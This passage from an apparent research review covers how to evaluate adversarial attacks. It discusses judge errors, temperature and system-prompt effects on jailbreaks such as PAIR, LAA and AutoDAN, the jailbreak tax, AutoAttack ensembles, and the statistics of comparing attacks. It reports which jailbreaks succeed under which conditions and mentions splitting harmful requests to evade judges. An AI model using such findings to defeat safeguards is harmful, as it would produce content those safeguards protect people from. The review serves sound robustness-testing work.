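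To choose between attacks, a tester should therefore check a sample of responses from each attack by hand.

### The best of many responses

The formula for repeated tries in the previous section also applies to a judge's mistakes, if they are independent. Suppose that a target gives only harmless responses, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of them as successes. Over 50 responses, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. An attack that never worked would appear to succeed on nearly two-thirds of requests:

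| Judge's error rate | 1 response | 5 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 92% | 99% |

The lowest error rate of this kind in Mu's comparison was 3.9%, on a set that contained no refusals. Judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals, which are most of what a well-defended model produces. Their mistakes also aren't fully independent, because a judge tends to treat similar responses alike. Both points suggest that the real effect is smaller than the table shows. But an attack that uses the judge to guide its search may make the effect larger, since it will keep looking for responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

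Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack, at the default temperature of the program running the model. With a single response per request, the success rate had been 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% according to the keyword judge, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3.

Qwen3 could have produced the 50% success rate by misjudging only 0.7% of responses. One of the authors read the responses and estimated the rate at about 42%, so most of the successes are probably real, though that reading was informal and subjective.

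Sending the unchanged request 100 times, as this experiment did, beat all eight attacks on Llama 2, none of which scored above 30% with Qwen3 as the judge. The comparison is unfair to the attacks, which had at most 25 responses per request. A fair baseline for an attack with 25 responses would be to send the unchanged request 25 times.

A second judge can catch many false successes if it checks only the response that the first one selected. If each judge has a 2% error rate and their mistakes are independent, the 64% in the example falls to about 1.3%. Two judges built on similar language models are likely to share some mistakes, so a person or a different kind of judge would be a better check.

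### How random are the target's responses?

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. In principle, a model at temperature 0 always chooses the most likely word. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out that GPT-4's responses varied even at 0, and argue that a single response is too unreliable for judging a jailbreak.

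They therefore sampled ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open models. They call the average of the ten StrongREJECT scores the jailbreak's strength and use the highest score to measure its success. These measures can favour different attacks. Suppose one attack scores 0.6 every time, while another scores 1.0 once and 0 the other nine times:

| Attack | Average score | Highest score |
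|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Erratic | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If a test used only one response, the steady attack would win nine times out of ten. The highest score across several responses matters more if the attacker can try again, but the judge's mistakes also affect it more, so a tester should report both scores.

Changing the target's temperature can also affect some attacks more than others. LAA searches for jailbreaks using the target's next-word probabilities. When Park and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama-2-7B from 0 to 1, LAA's success rate rose from 2% to 20%, while PAIR's showed no clear trend. The original results for LAA were obtained at a temperature of 1, those for AutoDAN at 0.7 and those for PAIR at 0. Comparing success rates from the three original papers would therefore mix the effect of the attack with that of the temperature.

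### The same attack under another system prompt

Developers usually give a chatbot standing instructions in a system prompt, such as a role to play or a tone to use. Most tests of jailbreaks use a default setup without such a role. Park and colleagues prepared three attacks in the default setup on seven open models, then ran them unchanged under five system prompts. Each prompt describes one of the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology and has nothing to do with safety. These were the success rates on Llama-2-7B, in percent:

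| System prompt | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Openness | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Conscientiousness | 2 | 58 | 16 |
| Extraversion | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| Agreeableness | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 44 | 18 |

LAA is the weakest attack by default and by far the strongest when the system prompt describes a conscientious person. Ordinary roles that people had shared online had a similar effect. Across 15 of these roles, LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B ranged from 10% to 86%.

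However, this was the only one of the seven models on which the leading attack changed. On the other six, LAA came first under every system prompt, apart from one tie with AutoDAN. LAA's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90% to 38% under one prompt, but AutoDAN's fell too. System prompts matter a lot for estimating an attack's success rate. They usually mattered less for choosing among these three attacks, perhaps because LAA was so far ahead on most models.

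The large effect on Llama-2-7B also depends on the requests. It persisted when Park and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests, but on two other collections LAA never succeeded on this model with any of the six prompts. The judge is unlikely to explain the lack of successes, because they used a keyword judge for those tests, which usually overcounts successes.

The effects of the personality traits also depend on the attack and the model. The prompt that greatly helped LAA on one model made no difference to AutoDAN on that model, and it lowered LAA's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88% to 76%. To measure how well a particular product resists attacks, a tester should use that product's own system prompt.

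### What an attack does to the quality of the answer

An attack that gets past a refusal may also make the model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as a share of the model's normal performance, counting only the cases in which the jailbreak worked:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly. Attack A gets past the safeguards on 90% of questions, but its tax (the share of accuracy lost) is 50%, so accuracy on those questions falls to 40%. Attack B gets past them on only 60% of questions, but its tax is 5%, so accuracy falls only to 76%. A therefore gets correct answers to 36% of all questions, and B to about 46%. B is more useful, although A has the higher success rate.

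How much a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The gap is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, which weaker models often fail to decode. An attack may therefore seem to ruin answers because it was tested on weak models.

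Averaged over the models, the jailbreak tax was also higher on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mostly tested recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out a longer task, some of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models don't rely on jailbreaks to make the answers worse. Their results support this for question answering, but the preliminary test suggests that the tax may still be substantial for longer tasks.

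Multiple-choice questions have known answers, so measuring the tax doesn't require a judge. A StrongREJECT score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it's correct, so a jailbroken model could get full marks for detailed instructions that don't work.

### Are these problems really harder than the ones with images?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, and that research in the field may therefore fail to make meaningful progress. The evidence on jailbreaks supports the first claim. A tester can check an image attack by comparing two labels, but whether a jailbreak succeeded depends on a judgement about the response.

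No single definition of success would suit every request. Nguyen and colleagues note that a harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it, while instructions for a harmful activity may have to be correct to be useful. System prompts, which image classifiers don't have, complicate testing further. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same model.

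The evidence gives less support to the idea that the field can't measure progress. The largest reversals involve keyword judges, and researchers have had better judges since at least 2024. Human judges also agree fairly well with one another. The three annotators in Park and colleagues' study agreed on 93% of responses. This agreement doesn't settle whether an answer would help someone cause harm, but it's enough to identify a translation attack whose responses don't answer the request. Comparisons of image attacks also had serious problems, including unequal budgets and software that never searched for an adversarial example.

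The argument also applies less to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues accept that the attack's goal is often clear, since a program can check whether an assistant sent an email it shouldn't have. They think the main difficulties there are the range of possible attacks and the need for realistic test environments.

They also argue that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. This is their reply to the view that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a chatbot should never reveal such knowledge, whatever the input. A judge that scores one response at a time would miss a split request, because no single response would count as a success.

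For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions, as researchers once did for images by limiting the size of the perturbation. The multiple-choice tests used to measure the jailbreak tax are a step in this direction, although a model's accuracy on exam questions only roughly indicates how much it would help someone do harm.

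## Is it better to run one strong attack or to split the budget among several?

On most adversarially trained image classifiers, the best single attack comes within about two percentage points of what several attacks achieve together. The main reason to split the budget is that the best attack varies by model, and a usually strong attack can fail almost completely on an unusual defence.

### What a second attack adds

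In the four-input example used for the optimality score, attack B is weaker than attack A overall, but on the third input it needs a perturbation half as large as A's.

An ensemble runs several attacks on the same input and keeps the best result, so it can't do worse than its best member if every member runs in full. With a fixed budget, though, running a second attack uses queries that could have improved the first attack's result.

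*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, gives two reasons for combining attacks. Some attacks fail badly on certain models, and attacks with similar success rates may fool different images. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that each of AutoAttack's four components leaves on five CIFAR-10 models, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of about 8/255:

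| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry-style adversarial training | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| Substitute for the cross-entropy loss | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

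On the first model, the ensemble gains only 0.2 points over the best single attack. On the second, it gains 2.2 points over FAB-T, the largest such gain among the paper's 49 non-random models. Choosing the wrong single attack can overstate robust accuracy by far more. Someone who ran only APGD-CE on the third model would report 89.5% robust accuracy, when the correct figure is 0%.

If a tester could run only one of the four attacks, APGD-T would be the safest choice because it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the others.

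### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs its components in a fixed order, and each one works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool:

1. APGD-CE takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD-T takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, using a targeted version of the logit-ratio loss.
3. FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class as flat, moves towards the nearest point on it and repeats. It also tries nine classes.
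4. Square changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 forward passes and no gradients.

The user sets the norm and the perturbation size, and everything else is fixed. Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best one varies from model to model, so a poor choice can make a defence look robust. APGD starts with a step size of twice the permitted perturbation, then adjusts it automatically. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since that check.

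With these fixed settings, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. On the remaining model, the designers' attack found accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did, but it used 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each.

Fixed settings also limit what AutoAttack can find. Giving Square twice as many passes and ten restarts cut the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 20.4% to 8.0%, although the longer run covered only 500 images. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues cut it almost to zero. AutoAttack's designers call it a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

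### Which components earn their queries?

An ablation study removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, did this for AutoAttack with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, three adversarially trained models and k-Winners-Take-All. These are the success rates in percent at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ as each attack joins the sequence:

| Attacks run | WideResNet | ResNet-18 | XCiT transformer | k-Winners-Take-All | Queries per image (WideResNet) |
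|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 | 196 |
| and APGD-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 1,440 |
| and FAB-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 | 3,290 |
| and Square | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 6,683 |

On the three adversarially trained models, the first two attacks achieve nearly all of what the full set achieves, with about a fifth of the queries. But on k-Winners-Take-All, which masks its gradients, Square adds 11 points.

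FAB-T adds almost nothing in this table because it runs after APGD-T, which has already succeeded on nearly all the images that FAB-T can attack successfully. On its own, FAB-T is a strong attack, and it did slightly better than APGD-T on the second model in the earlier table.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for cases where the tester suspects masked gradients. But Square is one way to find out whether a model masks its gradients. A compromise that takes little compute would be to run Square on a few hundred images. If it fools the model on another 11% of images, as it did here, it should find about 22 new failures in a sample of 200.

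The study also concludes that random starts and EoT, which averages gradients over random choices, make little difference. The evidence on EoT is weak because none of the four models is randomised, so averaging could not help much. The experiment also seems to have done almost no averaging. Switching EoT on raised APGD-CE's query count on the WideResNet from 196 to 197, whereas averaging even two gradients at every step would have added about 100 backward passes.

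### Can one attack do the work of several?

A single attack can combine several search directions in its loss function. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* does this with PMA, the attack that came within 1% of a 17-attack combination on leading CIFAR-10 defences. PMA raises the probability margin, which is the gap between the most likely wrong class and the correct class:

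$$L_{\text{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y$$

Its gradient is a weighted sum of two others:

$$\nabla L_{\text{PM}} = p_y \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max} \nabla(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which makes the correct class less likely regardless of which other class becomes more likely. The second pushes the input towards the most likely wrong class. A single run therefore does part of what AutoAttack does with two separate attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T.

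Using fewer queries per image helps most when there are many images to test. A 100-step PMA run takes about 200 queries per image, compared with AutoAttack's 6,683 on the WideResNet. With the same number of queries, a tester could run AutoAttack on 1,000 images or PMA on about 33,000. If robust accuracy is around 50%, the standard error from sampling is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.3 with 33,000. The slightly weaker attack could therefore give a more precise estimate of accuracy overall. The advantage is smaller when comparing two models on the same images, because much of the sampling error cancels out.

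But PMA shares a weakness of cross-entropy. With the logits (400, 100, 0) from the earlier example, the probability margin is −1 and its gradient is zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. On a model that confident, PMA would have no gradient to follow, while an attack using the logit ratio would still work. The paper that introduced PMA also presents two ensembles built around it, so even that paper doesn't treat a single attack as sufficient for every purpose.

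### Buying the largest gain per query

Choosing an ensemble by hand is difficult because an attack's value depends on which others are already in the ensemble. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, which automates the choice with a greedy rule. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the combination of attack and number of steps that raises the success rate most per extra step.

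The rule works because adding attacks has diminishing returns. An image counts only once however many attacks fool it, so an attack added late can't add more successes than it would have added earlier. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the ensemble reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the model used to build the ensemble.

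Scionis and colleagues apply a similar rule to the whole accuracy curve in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They score each possible addition by

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{current score}}{\text{added queries}}$$

where the score is the optimality score averaged over a set of models. Suppose that in the four-input example attack A costs 300 queries and attack B costs 200. The first two steps are:

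| Step | Option | Score before | Score after | Gain per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add A | 0 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 1 | Add B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Add B to A | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The rule selects A first and then B, for a total of 500 queries. B gains 0.50 on its own but only 0.17 after A, because A has already found smaller perturbations for the other inputs. If A could gain more than 0.17 from another 200 queries, it would be better to keep running A than to split the budget.

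The greedy rule can also go wrong. If A needed 400 queries, B would have the higher gain per query, so the rule would pick B first. With a total budget of 500, that would leave 300 queries, too few for A, and the ensemble would score 0.50 when A alone would have scored 0.83. In *Adversarial Frontiers* the smallest allocation is 100 queries out of a budget of thousands, which makes this mistake less likely.

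### Where the queries went

The pool contains seven attacks that look for the smallest perturbation: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and APGD-min. APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues made from APGD, lowers its perturbation limit after each success and raises it after each failure, so a single run can replace a series of runs at different limits.

Most of the attacks can start from five random points, and all can aim at each of nine wrong classes. Each run uses at most 1,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 models, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested them on another 13, using 1,000 images per model. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue if necessary.

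The greedy rule divided the queries as follows:

| Norm | Budget of 4,000 | Budget of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero 3,200, PDPGD 600, FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| $\ell_1$ | APGD-min 2,900, PDPGD 800, FMN 300 | APGD-min 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| $\ell_2$ | APGD-min 1,600, PDGD 1,400, ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGD-min 2,900 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | APGD-min 3,200, FMN 800 | APGD-min 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

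With 12,000 queries, over 70% of the budget in every norm goes to extra runs of the same few attacks, from new starting points or towards other classes. Splitting the budget therefore involves repeating strong attacks at least as much as combining different ones.

DDN ranked first among $\ell_2$ attacks on ImageNet in AttackBench, but it receives no queries in the ensemble. The best single attack may add little to an ensemble if the other attacks already find equally small perturbations. The shorter runs may also have put DDN at a disadvantage, since AttackBench allowed each attack 2,000 queries instead of 1,000.

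### Did the ensembles beat AutoAttack?

On the 13 held-out models, the ensembles scored almost as well as on the 17 models used to build them. The average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 100. This table compares them with AutoAttack on the held-out models, with optimality scores multiplied by 100:

| | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, average score | 97.8 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
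| Ensemble with 4,000 queries, average score | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Ensemble with 12,000 queries, average score | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Models on which the larger ensemble's score matched or beat AutoAttack's | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models on which its accuracy result at the standard size matched or beat AutoAttack's | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The $\ell_2$ result is the most convincing. At the standard perturbation size, the 12,000-query ensemble reduced accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. On one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

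In $\ell_\infty$, the norm that researchers test most, the results of the single attack and the ensemble differ little. The ensemble scored higher on ten models, but by less than 0.4 points on six of them. On the five models in the last row, at the standard size, the two tied on four, and the ensemble won on the fifth by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000.

The scores also favour the ensembles because Scionis and colleagues calculated the frontier from their own pool, so an ensemble drawn from that pool will come close to it. AutoAttack's components weren't in the pool, so any smaller perturbations they found didn't change the frontier.

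The other advantage comes from how they drew AutoAttack's curve. AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time, so they ran it at ten sizes and joined the results with straight lines. Accuracy often falls quickly and then levels off when only the few hardest images to attack remain, and a straight line across such a stretch lies above the true curve. Suppose accuracy is 10% at size 2, 5% at 2.5, 1% at 4 and 0% at 6. Joining only the first and last points gives an area of 0.20 instead of about 0.09. With a clean accuracy of 90% and a frontier area of 1, this would lower AutoAttack's score by more than two points, about as much as its average deficit in $\ell_2$. The comparisons at the standard size don't depend on these lines and still favour the ensemble in $\ell_2$.

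The budgets also differ. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, and at the standard perturbation sizes it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the held-out models. The larger ensemble always uses 12,000. But a single run of the ensemble gives the accuracy at every perturbation size, while AutoAttack would need many separate runs to do the same.

The ensembles also lack a gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that a pool of gradient-based attacks can't properly test defences that mask gradients, so AutoAttack remains the safer test of an unfamiliar defence.

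### Ranking defences without choosing a size

*Adversarial Frontiers* also uses its ensembles to rank defences. Most of its CIFAR-10 defences moved substantially in the ranking when the $\ell_2$ perturbation size changed. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in $\ell_\infty$. Some of this movement probably means little, because all the models have near-zero accuracy at very large perturbation sizes.

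To avoid choosing a perturbation size, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each model's curve with the area under a defence frontier. The frontier is the curve of an imaginary model that is as hard to fool on each image as the real model that best resists attack on that image. Suppose the attacks need perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and 4 to fool model M on four images, and size 2 to fool model N on every image. The defence frontier is then 2, 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 2.75, so M scores 2.5/2.75 = 0.91 and N scores 2/2.75 = 0.73. But at size 1.5, N classifies all four images correctly and M only three, so N is the better choice for someone worried only about small perturbations, despite its lower score.

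The choice of norm matters even more. These are the ranks of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes (Gowal) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Trained against $\ell_1$ changes (Jiang) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Trained against $\ell_2$ changes (Rade) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Trained against all three (Maini) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

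Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the old model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model, because further queries can only lower its curve. The full test would give the same result, but this doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, since a stronger attack might lower the old model's curve even more.

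### Why did these results carry over to new models?

The ensembles did well on unseen models, whereas the ten attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues ranked best on an undefended model fell to a median rank of 445 on a hardened one. The results probably differ mainly because of the models used. Sheatsley and colleagues moved from undefended to adversarially trained models, while Scionis and colleagues both built and tested their ensembles on adversarially trained models. Seven of the 13 held-out models also share a source and a dataset with a model used to build the ensembles.

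An ensemble is also less sensitive to such changes. If one attack does badly on a new model, another may find almost the same perturbations, in which case the ensemble's score barely falls. A small loss in an attack's strength also lowers a score only slightly, though it can change a rank a lot.

AutoAE offers somewhat stronger evidence that ensembles carry over to models they weren't built on. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ and another for $\ell_2$, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, then ran them without any tuning on 45 leading defences, including some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all but one case, the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and an earlier automated method. But these defences came from the RobustBench leaderboard, where most defences use adversarial training. A harder test would be to build an ensemble on undefended models and run it on defended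 ones, or to exclude every model with a particular type of defence while building the ensemble and then test it on those models.

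## How should you choose an attack for a given purpose, attacker and budget?

A good way to choose an attack is to decide what the result is for, shortlist a few attacks of different kinds, try them on the actual target, and confirm the choice on new cases. Published rankings help with the shortlist, but they can't replace the trial, because attacks rank differently depending on the target, the attacker's access, the budget and the judge.

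### The procedure

| Step | What to decide | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the result will be used for | Expert advice |
| 2. Threat model | The attacker's access and the permitted changes | Expert advice, plus evidence that access changes the ranking |
| 3. Scarce resource | Queries, target calls, computing time or people's time | Experiments in which the budget reversed the ranking |
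| 4. Shortlist | A few attacks from different families | Expert advice and experiments with ensembles |
| 5. Pilot | How the shortlisted attacks do on the actual target | Experiments in which the target changed the ranking |
| 6. Confirmation | Whether the winner does as well on new cases | Statistical theory |
| 7. Stopping | When more effort is no longer worthwhile | Expert advice and some arithmetic |

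None of the studies discussed so far tests the procedure as a whole, so the case for it depends on the separate steps.

The purpose comes first because it determines what a good attack is. Carlini and colleagues point out that a test of a spam filter against outsiders should look very different from a test of the worst case for a self-driving car. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. Developers have further uses for attacks:

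| Purpose | What the attack should do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a defence | Find as many failures as possible within the threat model | When more steps and different attacks find nothing new |
| Estimate realistic risk | Match what a likely attacker could afford | At that attacker's budget |
| Make training data | Produce many varied failures cheaply | When the training budget runs out |
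| Test for regressions | Run identically on every version of the model | After a fixed number of tries |

A static attack set is a poor measure of robustness, but it suits regression tests, which check whether anything has changed. The set should include some attacks that succeed, because if they all fail already, it can't show an improvement and will miss all but a large decline. To generate training data, a few steps of PGD may be enough. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing the resulting model only with the attack used to train it, because the model may have overfitted to that attack.

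For the second step, a tester who wants to refute a published claim has to stay within the limits it states. If the claim is that a defence withstands $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with an $\ell_2$ change above 1.5 doesn't refute it, even if the $\ell_\infty$ change is small, though the result is still useful.

In the third step, it helps to separate the attacker's budget from the tester's. The attacker's budget is part of the threat model, while the tester's budget limits how accurate the answer can be. For white-box attacks, usually only the tester's budget matters, because few plausible attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, as Carlini and colleagues note. The attacker's budget can matter more when the target is a chatbot that suspends accounts.

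The shortlist should contain different kinds of attack, since a second attack that fails for the same reason as the first adds little. Carlini and colleagues give BIM and PGD as an example of two attacks not worth running together. The best sources of candidates are comparisons that give every attack the same budget, such as the one by Cinà and colleagues.

A tester may also need to try several versions of one attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the jailbreak method PAIR with three different prompt templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests on Mistral-7B and 75% on Qwen3-0.6B. On both models, the other templates succeeded on some requests where the best one failed.

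The pilot has the most direct evidence behind it of any step. Sheatsley and colleagues found that the best attacks on an undefended model could rank far lower after adversarial training. A pilot also lets the tester adapt the attacks, which Athalye and colleagues showed can be decisive. If an attack fails completely, the tester should run it on a model known to be vulnerable. If it fails there too, the fault is probably in the attack or its code.

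### The strongest attacker or the likeliest one?

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to use the strongest attack that the threat model allows, and to assume in every evaluation an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as necessary finding the best attack. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues object in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics, and say this is why security staff haven't prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

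Apruzzese and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from industry. In a 2023 presentation of the paper, they report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a few of the others closely and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

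Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which a message has to pass several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers are meant to stop attacks that need many queries, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker gets little feedback. An attack that fools one model in a laboratory may therefore fail against the whole system.

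Finally, they looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries thus left out the time people spent, which matters to a real attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

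This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page misclassified with high confidence, which a strong gradient attack might produce. Victims may also fail to notice sophisticated attacks or choose not to report them. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their claim that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

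More recently, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument for network intrusion detection. It says that an intruder can't see the detector's gradients or send it test queries, and that blind changes to the traffic are the most practical attack. The paper uses this to argue against expensive defences, so it isn't a neutral source.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues instead that an attacker without gradients could try many random changes and keep the best. A gradient attack would then be a faster way for the tester to find the same weaknesses. The paper assumes, without testing it, that the two searches work alike. On inputs with many features, random search could be so much slower that a real attacker would give up.

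Carlini and colleagues reply more generally that any model able to withstand every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same limits, but the reverse isn't true. They add that attackers who use simple tactics today may stop doing so once a defence blocks them.

Carlini and colleagues agree with Apruzzese and colleagues that a defence meant for security should assume a realistic attacker. They also accept that even a small loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm. The two groups disagree about attackers who don't know how a defence works. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying them, while Apruzzese and colleagues think a defence that stops only such attackers is still valuable because they are the most common kind. The second view seems right for a company deciding what to buy, but stopping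 only these attackers doesn't show that a model is robust.

Cost can help you decide which attacks to expect. Suppose that each successful fraud earns $300 and each attempt costs $5. A simple method that works 5% of the time makes an average profit of $10 per attempt. A sophisticated method that works 50% of the time makes $145 per attempt, but costs $2,000 to develop, so its total profit overtakes the simple method's only at the fifteenth attempt. Someone who expects to be blocked after ten attempts would choose the simple method, while a gang that can make thousands of attempts would choose the sophisticated one. If someone publishes the sophisticated method, the development cost nearly disappears and both attackers have a reason to use it.

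It makes sense to assume the strongest attacker when comparing defences, when a model's weights are public, or when a single failure would be disastrous. Assuming a likely attacker is better for forecasting losses or deciding which weakness to fix first. A developer may need to test against both, and should report the results separately because they measure different risks.

### How many cases does a comparison need?

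Many evaluations don't consider whether a difference between attacks could be due to chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that about 5% of the jailbreak papers it reviewed used statistical tests to account for variation in success rates.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic formulas for tests of language models, and they work equally well for attacks. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases, the standard error of its success rate is

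$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For two attacks tested on separate sets of cases, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 times this value. With 50 cases each and success rates near 60%, each attack has a standard error of 6.9 points and the difference has one of 9.8 points, so the attacks must differ by about 19 points:

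| Cases per attack | Smallest significant difference | True difference needed for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 27 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 19 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

The last column is the one to use when planning a test. If the true difference is exactly 19 points, a test with 50 cases per attack will miss it about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 19 as above it.

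Running both attacks on the same cases usually helps. Some requests are easy for almost any attack and others are hard for all of them. With separate sets, one attack may get more of the easy requests by luck. With a shared set, that luck cancels out, and only the cases on which the attacks disagree affect the comparison. If $b$ is the share of cases on which only A succeeds and $c$ the share on which only B succeeds, the standard error of the difference is approximately

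$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

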